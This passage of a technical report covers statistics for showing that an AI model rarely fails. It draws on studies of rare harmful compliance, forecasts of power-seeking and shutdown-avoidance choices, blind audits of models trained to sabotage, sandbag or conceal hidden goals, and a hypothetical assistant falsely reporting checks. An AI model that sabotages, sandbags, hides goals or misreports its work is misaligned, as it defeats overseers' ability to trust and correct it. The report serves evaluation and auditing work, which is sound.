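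The first experiment shows how little a single answer per question reveals. It tested five models on 313 harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times on each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent. Importance sampling reproduced the failure rates from those 10,000 samples using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

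They also tested two models for hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage grew as the behavior became rarer. These results are the closest evidence for Failure A, which includes a made-up claim to have checked all four battalions.

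The method is of limited use for the assistant, partly because each estimate describes one wording of one question, and rewording the question can change the estimate enormously. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would answer one demeaning request harmfully 5 times in a trillion, but the worst of 25 innocuous rewordings raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. When they checked the method's accuracy, they also excluded questions that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples, so nobody has verified the very lowest estimates.

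Long answers are also difficult, because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the altered copy made each of 5,000 tokens just 1 percent more likely, its probability for the whole answer would differ from the original's by a factor of about 10²¹. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by letting the copy write only the opening of an answer and having the original finish it. They haven't yet tried the method on reasoning models or on conversations of several turns. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a program office would need the supplier's cooperation. It produces an estimate but no upper bound that a pass rule could use.

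### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain near misses, and some researchers try to extrapolate from them. The forerunner of this work is *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024), which studies how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely output, when that happens too rarely for random sampling to catch. Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling over inputs and a method that splits each sample's internal activations into two parts and recombines them across samples, turning n samples into n² artificial ones.

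*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero. Recombination tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of 1 in 100,000 might become five steps of 1 in 10. It was less biased than recombination, but an evaluator who fears underestimates more than false alarms might still prefer recombination. All three methods give only estimates, and they were tested on single tokens from tiny models, a much simpler case than a false report about fuel.

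Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended the idea to whole behaviors in commercial models. They start from each input's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behavior when it answers that input once. If the model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single trial will almost always end in a refusal, but the elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 measures how close the request is to causing a failure.

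They convert each elicitation probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that at the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer inputs.

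Suppose that, on the fitted line, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and a straight line implies that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 10^−2.25, or 1 in 178, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 49. Testers could thus predict a fairly serious weakness from a test of 1,000 requests in which it never appeared.

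Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most forecasts, they used the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, because this takes little compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time overall, and 86 percent when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

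Across all settings, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast is somewhat cautious, since an unbiased one would be too low half the time, but a 95 percent upper bound may be too low only 5 percent of the time. A buyer could multiply every forecast by ten. In the 900-to-90,000 setting, this would have covered the true value at least 86 percent of the time, but the same coverage isn't guaranteed for another model or behavior. Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates to future work, so the method can't yet support a pass rule.

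The forecast is also for the worst input, whereas a demonstration test measures the failure rate over all inputs. Jones and colleagues separately forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each request once, which is closer to what a buyer needs. These forecasts, made from 1,000 test requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Jones and colleagues' study of misaligned actions is more relevant to deception. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a job, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability of a bad choice above one half, which is when a forecast matters most. They point out that a model's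 answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the highest-risk prompts was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

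They identify two reasons for such errors. The scores may rise faster among rare inputs than a straight line allows, or the test may lack a rare kind of input altogether. If one request in 10,000 is of a kind that reliably makes the model fail, a test of 900 requests has only a 9 percent chance of including one, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of input and cannot be used to predict these failures. The stratified example has the same weakness, since no method can extrapolate to a group of inputs that it has never sampled and that behaves differently from the rest.

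Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in a game where the model must protect a password and in a simulated maze with traps. The training produces a new model, so a supplier would have to do it before the demonstration.

Angell and colleagues report a more favorable result. They used their estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. Their task was easier because they extrapolated by a factor of only about two, and rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups.

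### Lower bounds that hold with certainty

The lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues published in July 2026 have no sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. Every answer they count is harmful, but the search may miss some, so the true probability of a harmful answer is at least as large as the sum.

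If the scorer labels the answers correctly, the lower bound from this search always holds, whereas a confidence bound from sampling is wrong in a small fraction of tests. The search uses a direction in the model's activations that tends to accompany harmful text to choose which branches to explore. If that direction is a poor guide, the search finds less harmful text and the bound is lower, but still valid.

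The tree search took only about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, and each experiment, covering several settings, took about an hour on one H100, a data-center processor. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, which narrowed the probability of one only to between 0 and about 5 percent. The tree search showed that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million.

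A pass rule, however, needs an upper bound. A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds the tolerance, but it can't show that the model is within it. Across four of the experiments, the largest lower bound was about 1.3 in a million, too low to reject a model even at the strictest tolerance used here, 1 in 100,000. Each bound also covers only one fixed prompt. To get a bound for the assistant, the tester would have to multiply it by that prompt's share of all traffic, which is tiny for most prompts. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts.

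The method assumes that once an answer has become harmful, nothing that follows can make it harmless. That is reasonable for a harmful recipe, but it may not hold for failure A, because the assistant might wrongly claim to have checked all four battalions and then correct itself in the next sentence.

In principle, the same search could also give a guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate, which is one minus the total probability of the harmless answers it finds. To demonstrate a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 for a single prompt, the search would have to find harmless answers that together account for at least 99.999 percent of the probability. This may be feasible when the model can only answer yes or no. But a page of text has so many possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, that the upper bound would stay close to 100 percent.

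## The case for combining tests with prior evidence

A buyer usually knows something about a model before the test begins, such as how its predecessor behaved or what the developer's own audits found. The classical zero-failure test does not use this knowledge. A Bayesian test starts from a stated belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. The calculation with 1,000 flare designs was a simple version of this.

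### Adding imaginary trials to real ones

The starting belief, or *prior*, is a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*. For pass/fail trials, statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* (Rahrouh, 2005) interprets them as the results of an imaginary earlier test with *a* failures and *b* successes.

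With a = 1, the prior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1). The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and multiplying the two gives a density of the same form with b + n in place of b. After a clean test, therefore,

probability that the failure rate exceeds p_max = (1 − p_max)^(b + n)

This is the success-run formula with b imaginary trials added to the n real ones. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and a probability of 95 percent, b + n must reach 2,995. If b is 1, every failure rate is equally likely before the test, and the test takes 2,994 trials. If b is 999, the prior has a mean of 1 in 1,000, and the test takes 1,996 trials. A prior with its mean at the tolerance saves about a third of the trials at any low tolerance.

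Such a prior already gives the model a 63 percent chance of being within the tolerance, though it may look neutral. The distribution's long tail of high failure rates pulls its mean above most of the likely values.

Unlike a classical confidence level, the 95 percent here is the probability that this particular model's failure rate is within the tolerance, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

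### What could justify b

Choosing b = 999 treats the buyer's prior knowledge as equivalent to about 1,000 clean tasks, performed by this version of the assistant on the headquarters' own mix of work. The obvious source of that knowledge is an earlier version. Suppose the March version completed 5,000 tasks without a false report, and the supplier then updated it. Counting all 5,000 tasks would make any further test unnecessary. Counting a fifth of them gives b = 1,000, but no formula determines what fraction to count. That depends on how much the update changed the assistant, which the supplier may know and the buyer probably doesn't.

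A developer's audit is even harder to convert into imaginary trials. Its scenarios are usually meant to provoke bad behavior, so 2,000 of them could count as more than 2,000 ordinary tasks, or as fewer if they are unlike anything the headquarters does.

A single value of b also may not reflect a buyer's concern about a specific fault. Suppose the buyer accepts b = 999 but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the update introduced a fault that makes the assistant fail exactly 1 time in 1,000. After 1,996 clean trials, this possibility lowers the probability that the model is better than the tolerance from 95 percent to 91 percent.

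Defense testers already combine different kinds of evidence when they have to. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) describes the Littoral Combat Ship, whose core systems needed an 80 percent chance of completing a 30-day mission without a failure. Some of these systems run continuously and others work on demand, and DOT&E saw no universally acceptable classical way to combine their records. The briefing recommends "modern analytical techniques" but doesn't name Bayesian ones. The ship's problem is also easier than the assistant's, because all the records came from the ship's own systems.

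### How sensitive the test is to the prior

Rahrouh found that the required number of tests depends heavily on the prior, and above all on a. One calculation in the thesis asks how many clean tests a buyer needs for a 95 percent chance that the system will then complete a random number of tasks, ten on average, without a failure. With b = 0, the answers are:

| Imaginary failures (a) | Clean tests needed |
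|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 93 |
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 383 |
| 3 | 577 |

Statisticians sometimes recommend a = b = 1/2 as a prior that carries little information. For the assistant, at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, this prior would cut the test to about 1,920 trials, fewer than with b = 999, even though its mean failure rate is 50 percent. The test is shorter because the prior puts much of its probability close to zero, and a test with no failures favors those values.

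Sorting tasks into types can also change the number of tests required. For 100 future tasks of a single type, with a = 1, Rahrouh's method requires 1,900 clean tests for a 95 percent chance of no failures. If the tester divides the same 100 tasks equally among four types and gives each type its own prior with a = 1, the total rises to 7,749, because the tester has assumed four imaginary failures instead of one. Setting a to 1/4 for each type brings the total back to 1,902.

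Rahrouh favors a = 1 and b = 0 for demonstrations because a buyer who asks for one probably wants to rely only on the test. With those values, the chance of completing N more tasks after n without a failure is n/(n + N), the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for someone with no prior opinion. This choice protects the buyer from an optimistic prior but gives up the reduction in testing that made the Bayesian test attractive.

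### The least favorable prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* keeps some of the saving without requiring a complete prior. The buyer states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least support for accepting the system. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), evidence from before the test has to justify each stated belief.

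Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the simplest case. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal, which is well below the tolerance. The least favorable prior then puts probability θ exactly at the goal, because a better model would be more likely to produce a clean test. It puts the remaining 1 − θ at the tolerance, because that is the unacceptable model most likely to pass. After n independent trials without a failure,

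odds that the model is acceptable = θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − goal) / (1 − p_max))^n

Suppose the buyer's goal for the assistant is 1 in 10,000, with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The number of clean trials needed for 95 percent probability depends on the confidence at the start:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
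| 95% | 0 |

A buyer with 50 percent prior confidence needs more trials than the 2,995 required by the classical test, so a weak prior belief doesn't help. At 75 percent, the figure in one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the buyer needs about a third fewer trials than the classical test requires.

A beta prior with a = 1 can express the same 75 percent belief, but b would have to be about 13,900. The buyer would then be more than 99.999 percent sure that the assistant was within the tolerance before running any trials. The buyer never stated this near-certainty, which comes entirely from the shape of the distribution. The conservative method removes it.

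Some software justifies stronger prior confidence. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system simple enough that an assessor might be 70 percent confident it has no faults. They don't allow this for automated vehicles, which depend on imperfect machine learning, as language models clearly do too. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applies the worst-case approach to the probability that software will run without failure in future. A headquarters worried about a single leak would want this figure.

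### The cost of accepting a bad model

Kaur's method reduces the prior to the odds between two stated failure rates. One belongs to a bad model at the tolerance, p_max, and the other to a good model that fails half as often, p_good. A test of n trials without a failure multiplies the odds that the model is bad by

((1 − p_max) / (1 − p_good))^n

This is the likelihood ratio L from the sequential test when no failures occur. For failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the classical test's 2,995 trials without a failure give a ratio of 0.22, so they cut the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of only about 4.5.

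Whether that is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If accepting a bad model costs C times as much as rejecting a good one, the buyer should accept once the odds that the model is bad are no more than 1 to C. The clean test must therefore bring the likelihood ratio down to

1 / (C × prior odds that the model is bad)

For the regulator in Kaur's example, with C at 100 and even odds, the ratio must fall to 0.01, which takes 9,204 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. With a budget of 100,000 trials, this regulator could reach that ratio only for failure rates above about 1 in 10,900. For a rarer failure, the regulator would be unwilling to deploy even if all 100,000 trials passed.

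Prior evidence moves this boundary. If earlier evidence makes it ten times as likely that the model is good as that it is bad, 4,602 trials are enough for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 trials are enough for a rate of about 1 in 21,700. At prior odds of 100 to 1, a regulator following the rule would deploy the model without any test.

The number of trials needed also depends on the two failure rates. It falls from 9,204 to 5,115 if the good model fails a tenth as often as the bad one instead of half as often. The buyer should therefore fix both rates, along with C and the prior odds, before the test begins.

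### Trying the procedure on a model known to be faulty

Audits can supply prior odds. In an audit, people or other models probe for problems however seems promising instead of running random tasks. A clean audit is good evidence only if the same audit would probably have exposed a faulty model. Testers can measure this with a *positive control*, a model deliberately built to have the fault. They also need a *negative control*, a model they believe to be sound.

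If the audit flags a share d of faulty models and a share f of sound ones, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Kaur gives illustrative figures for an audit that flags 90 percent of faulty models. If it flags 10 percent of sound models, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of nine. About 4,400 random trials without a failure would provide the same evidence for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. If the audit flags 85 percent of sound models, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it flags 90 percent, a clean result provides no evidence, because faulty and sound models are equally likely to pass.

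A developer who reports only that its audit catches 90 percent of faulty models could be using any of these three audits. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models suitable as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures detect these models.

The whole audit counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, because each probe depends on the previous answer. Repeating the audit means starting again with a different operator or random seed. The control must also resemble the model under test, and if that model recognizes the audit, its failures may be harder to find than the control's were.

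### Blind audits of deliberately faulty models

Researchers have run several such controls since Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which teams investigated a model without knowing what hidden objective its developers had trained into it.

The most encouraging result comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behavior. A researcher who didn't know which model was which then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly.

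On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually detected the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of them. This was also an easy case, because the models had not been trained in concealment.

Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, so the success probably wasn't luck. But five models are far too few to measure the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. By the Clopper-Pearson method, catching three of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent, and flagging none of two with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent.

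In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, meaning that they hide an ability during a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and gave three benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, cleared the other, and flagged all three benign models. When the rules then let them retrain the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say their sample can't support estimates of detection rates.

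*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is large enough to estimate how often an investigation finds a hidden behavior. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts.

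Results varied widely around these averages. The best tool succeeded 87 percent of the time on models that learned their behavior from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. It helped much less with models that learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also received the stronger training. With ordinary chat, the agent recognized a hidden attitude to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Testing an audit on a control with one fault therefore gives little information about how well it would find another.

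All 56 models were faulty, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. Even if it never did, an audit that found no fault would cut the odds of a fault by a factor of only 2.4, given a detection rate of 58 percent.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an auditing agent with a full set of tools, including access to the training data, caught 56.2 percent of harmful fine-tuned models and flagged 1 percent of benign ones. A flag from this audit is a good reason to reject a model because it multiplies the odds of a fault by about 56. A clean result divides those odds by only about 2.3, so it is a weak reason to accept a model.

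In the regulator's case, that clean result would reduce the required test from 9,204 trials to about 7,570, saving roughly $1,000 at the earlier estimate of 60 cents per automated two-minute task. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it would save about 163,000 trials, or $98,000. Both savings depend on the audit catching a model that fails this rarely as often as it caught the controls. That seems unlikely, because researchers build controls to show their faults fairly often.

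### When the prior does most of the work

The main objection to using prior evidence is that it matters most at the lowest tolerances, where testing can do least to check it. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000,000 and a budget of 100,000 trials, a beta prior would need a b of about 2.9 million, so the real trials would make up only 3 percent of the evidence. The conservative method gives a similar result. A buyer whose goal is 1 in 10 million must be 94.6 percent confident of meeting it before the test to be 95 percent confident of an acceptable model afterwards. The 100,000 trials, which cost about $60,000, add less than half a percentage point of confidence.

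Rahrouh accepts that accurate prior information can be useful but would not normally rely on it entirely for highly reliable systems. Commercial pressure makes such reliance riskier, because a supplier has a strong incentive to argue for a larger b. Under a classical plan, the supplier can't dispute the 2,995 trials once the buyer has set the tolerance and confidence.

One argument for using prior evidence is that a buyer who needs a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and accepts a model after 100,000 clean trials is already relying on prior beliefs. By the rule of three, those trials support a rate of only about 1 in 33,000, so the buyer's beliefs have to cover the rest. A Bayesian plan states those beliefs as a number, which a reviewer can dispute. If the reviewer thinks 80 percent is a fairer starting point than 94.6 percent, the same clean test raises it only to 81 percent, and the model fails.

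This is a good reason to write the prior down, but the prior may still be wrong. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a skeptical buyer who starts at 50 percent can reach a decision with 3,270 automated trials for about $2,000, so the prior hardly matters. At 1 in 1,000,000, the same buyer would need 3.3 million trials, costing about $2 million. If the buyer can't pay for them, the decision depends on the judgment of whoever supplied the 94.6 percent.

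## Whether the trials are independent

Every sample size so far depends on the assumption that the trials are independent. For hardware this is often a fair approximation. Two flares from the same line differ slightly in their primer and casing, and the parts of two radios wear at different rates, so failures occur more or less at random across units and operating hours. A bad batch of primer would break the assumption for flares too. Copies of a language model have no such differences. If the headquarters assistant misreports a fuel check because two databases disagree in a particular way, every copy may do the same whenever that task comes up. Running the task on a hundred copies would then provide little more evidence than running it once.

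### Two sources of chance

Both the input in a trial and the output the model samples for it are random. Each input has its own probability of failure, which may be zero, one or anything in between. The true failure rate p is the average of these probabilities over the inputs the model receives in use.

The success-run formula holds even when some inputs are far riskier than others, as long as the tester draws a new input at random from ordinary use for every trial and takes one output. Independence therefore depends at least as much on how the tester picks inputs as on the model. The trials are no longer independent when the tester reuses inputs or writes batches of similar ones.

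Independence also fails when something carries over from one run to the next, as when models in the AI Security Institute's exercise found accounts left by earlier runs. Salako and Zhao list similar causes in ordinary software. A controller's slowly changing input can stay for many runs in a range where the controller fails, or a failure can corrupt memory and make the next failure more likely. They consider independence reasonable for a system that is rarely called on and resets between calls. An assistant that starts each task with no memory is close to such a system if the tester also resets its databases and message channels.

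### Repeating the same inputs

Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs always triggers a failure, and no other input ever does. A tester who runs 3,000 distinct inputs once each misses the fault with probability 0.999^3000, or 5 percent. A tester who runs 100 inputs 30 times each also has 3,000 trials, but misses it with probability 0.999^100, or 90 percent, because repeating a harmless input always gives a clean result.

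The next table compares three models, all with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It gives the chance that each model gets through 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Test | Every input fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 100 inputs fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 1,000 inputs always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 inputs, once each | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 inputs, 3 times each | 5% | 7% | 37% |
| 300 inputs, 10 times each | 5% | 14% | 74% |
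| 100 inputs, 30 times each | 5% | 38% | 90% |

Running each input once keeps the buyer's risk at 5 percent for all three models. Repeating inputs is harmless only if every input has the same probability of failure, which a tester cannot know beforehand.

Testers may want to repeat inputs because new ones are expensive to write. By the earlier estimates for a two-minute task, a person charges $100 to write an input, while running the model and scoring the record automatically costs $0.36 per run. Testing 3,000 distinct inputs once each would cost about $301,000, and testing 100 inputs 30 times each would cost about $11,000.

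Failures can cluster in the same way in use. If each headquarters sends its own fixed set of 100 queries every day, and 1 in 1,000 possible queries always fails, about nine in ten headquarters would never see a failure and the rest would see at least one every day. The average failure rate would still be 1 in 1,000, but each headquarters would have a rate of either zero or at least 1 in 100.

### The design effect

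Survey statisticians measure the loss from clustered trials with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the *intra-cluster correlation*. ρ is 0 when two results from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and 1 when results within a group always match. The *effective sample size* is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

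The formula comes from the variance of the number of failures in a group. For m independent trials, this variance is m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials in the group, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The prompts in a group need not be exact repeats. Kaur points out that test authors write many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so results within a family of related prompts tend to agree. At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 with 10 prompts per family and 3.4 with 25. In the second case, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. In the table above, the correlation is 0 for the model whose inputs all carry the same risk, about 0.1 for the model that fails 1 time in 10 on some inputs, and 1 for the model whose failures are fixed to particular inputs.

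### From correlation to a bound

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, because that bound requires a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. The design effect also describes only the variance of the failure count. A zero-failure rule depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which can differ considerably between two tests with the same variance.

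The *beta-binomial model* gives that probability directly. It assumes that each input's failure probability comes from a beta distribution, the same family that served as a prior in the Bayesian test. For a failure rate p and correlation ρ, the distribution's parameters are

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The chance that one input gives m outputs without a failure is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. The tester raises this to the power of the number of inputs, sets the result equal to 0.05, and solves for p by computer. For a clean test of 100 inputs with 30 outputs each, the 95 percent upper bounds are:

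| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 2,326 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 880 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 450 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 130 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 34 |

When a run has no failures, the shortcut is too pessimistic, at some correlations by a factor of two. But other patterns of failure can give a higher bound than the beta-binomial. If a few inputs fail at one fixed rate and the rest never fail, a correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 1 in 320, compared with 1 in 450 under the beta-binomial.

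The larger difficulty is finding ρ. A tester can't estimate it from a clean run, because it takes some failures to see whether they fall on the same inputs. Kaur's reporting template accepts an upper limit on ρ instead of an estimate, and a tester could take one from an earlier version of the model or from a pilot test. If there is no basis for a limit, it is safest to count each distinct input once. The resulting bound of 1 in 34 holds for any correlation, because the model can't be more likely to get through 30 runs of an input without failing than to get through one.

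### An unclear denominator

Readers sometimes cannot tell which kind of trial a published result counts. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023), which reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

But users receive responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card doesn't report how many of these were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of responses. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, so results for the same prompt varied.

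The gap in reporting seems to be widespread. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine described how the trials depended on one another.

### What repeated sampling finds

Recent studies have measured how much a model's outputs vary when the same prompt is sampled many times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answer each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average across models falls from 25 to 11 percent.

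For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label 92.5 percent of the time. Agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Even temperature 0 didn't remove the variation. Llama gave five identical answers to only 73 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 18 percent, probably because of small rounding differences in the processors. (The model that assigned the labels also contributed some of the changes.)

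The unstable requests were clustered by topic. In an exploratory breakdown, 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test set with many copyright requests would therefore be a poor guide to how often verdicts change on other topics.

A demonstration test only has to bound the average failure rate, and one answer per request estimates that rate without bias, because chance refusals on some requests balance chance compliance on others. Larsen concludes that one answer per request isn't enough for a reliable safety assessment, which is right if the aim is to label each request as safe or unsafe for a given model. Majority labels would be worse for a demonstration test, because a request that the model obeys 8 times in 20 would count as safe.

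In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave 90 prompts from 18 risk categories to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as it might in a typical benchmark, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For every model, fewer prompts stayed free of failures as the number of answers rose.

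Only repetition exposed the intermittent failures, in which a model refused a request on some attempts and complied on others. If a prompt fails 5 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures is 86 percent in three attempts but less than 1 percent in 100. A shorter account, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that the estimate for most prompts settled after about 20 to 50 answers.

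Broadwater also argues that shallow testing hides differences between models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 on the three-answer test, but failed on 7.8 and 19.5 percent of answers in the deeper one. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. Repetition is unlikely to explain the gap between the tests, because with the same prompts and temperature, three answers per prompt give the same failure rate on average as a hundred. Even with half credit for evasive answers, Gemma's failures in the deeper test would give it a score of about 0.88, so the two tests probably scored answers differently.

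The study is more useful as evidence of how strongly failures cluster on particular prompts. The shorter account, which reports about 225 prompts instead of 90, gives an average failure rate of 14.4 percent over three answers. If failures were independent at that rate, 63 percent of the prompt-model pairs would have no failures, but 81.7 percent had none. Fitting a beta-binomial to these two figures gives a correlation of about 0.8 between answers in the same pair, though differences between the models account for a small part of that. At that correlation, the 9,000 answers that Broadwater collected from each model at temperature 0 carry about as much information about the failure rate over all prompts as 110 independent trials. Broadwater treats independence only as a working approximation, but calculates the margins of error for the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts, which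 accounts for this clustering.

### When clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao's 2023 paper studies a different kind of dependence, in which each result affects the next. Their model has two parameters: the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. Trials are independent when λ equals p. When λ is higher, failures bunch together, which is *positive correlation*. When λ is lower, failures and successes tend to alternate, which is *negative correlation*. The chance of n trials without a failure is

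(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

If λ equals p, this reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, it is 1 − p for every n, because every trial has the same outcome as the first.

The conservative Bayesian test can be extended to allow for positively correlated trials. The assessor states a probability, usually small, that the trials are positively correlated, in addition to a confidence that the system meets its goal. When no failures are observed, the least favorable prior assigns all of the probability of correlation to a system with a failure rate at the tolerance and λ = 1.

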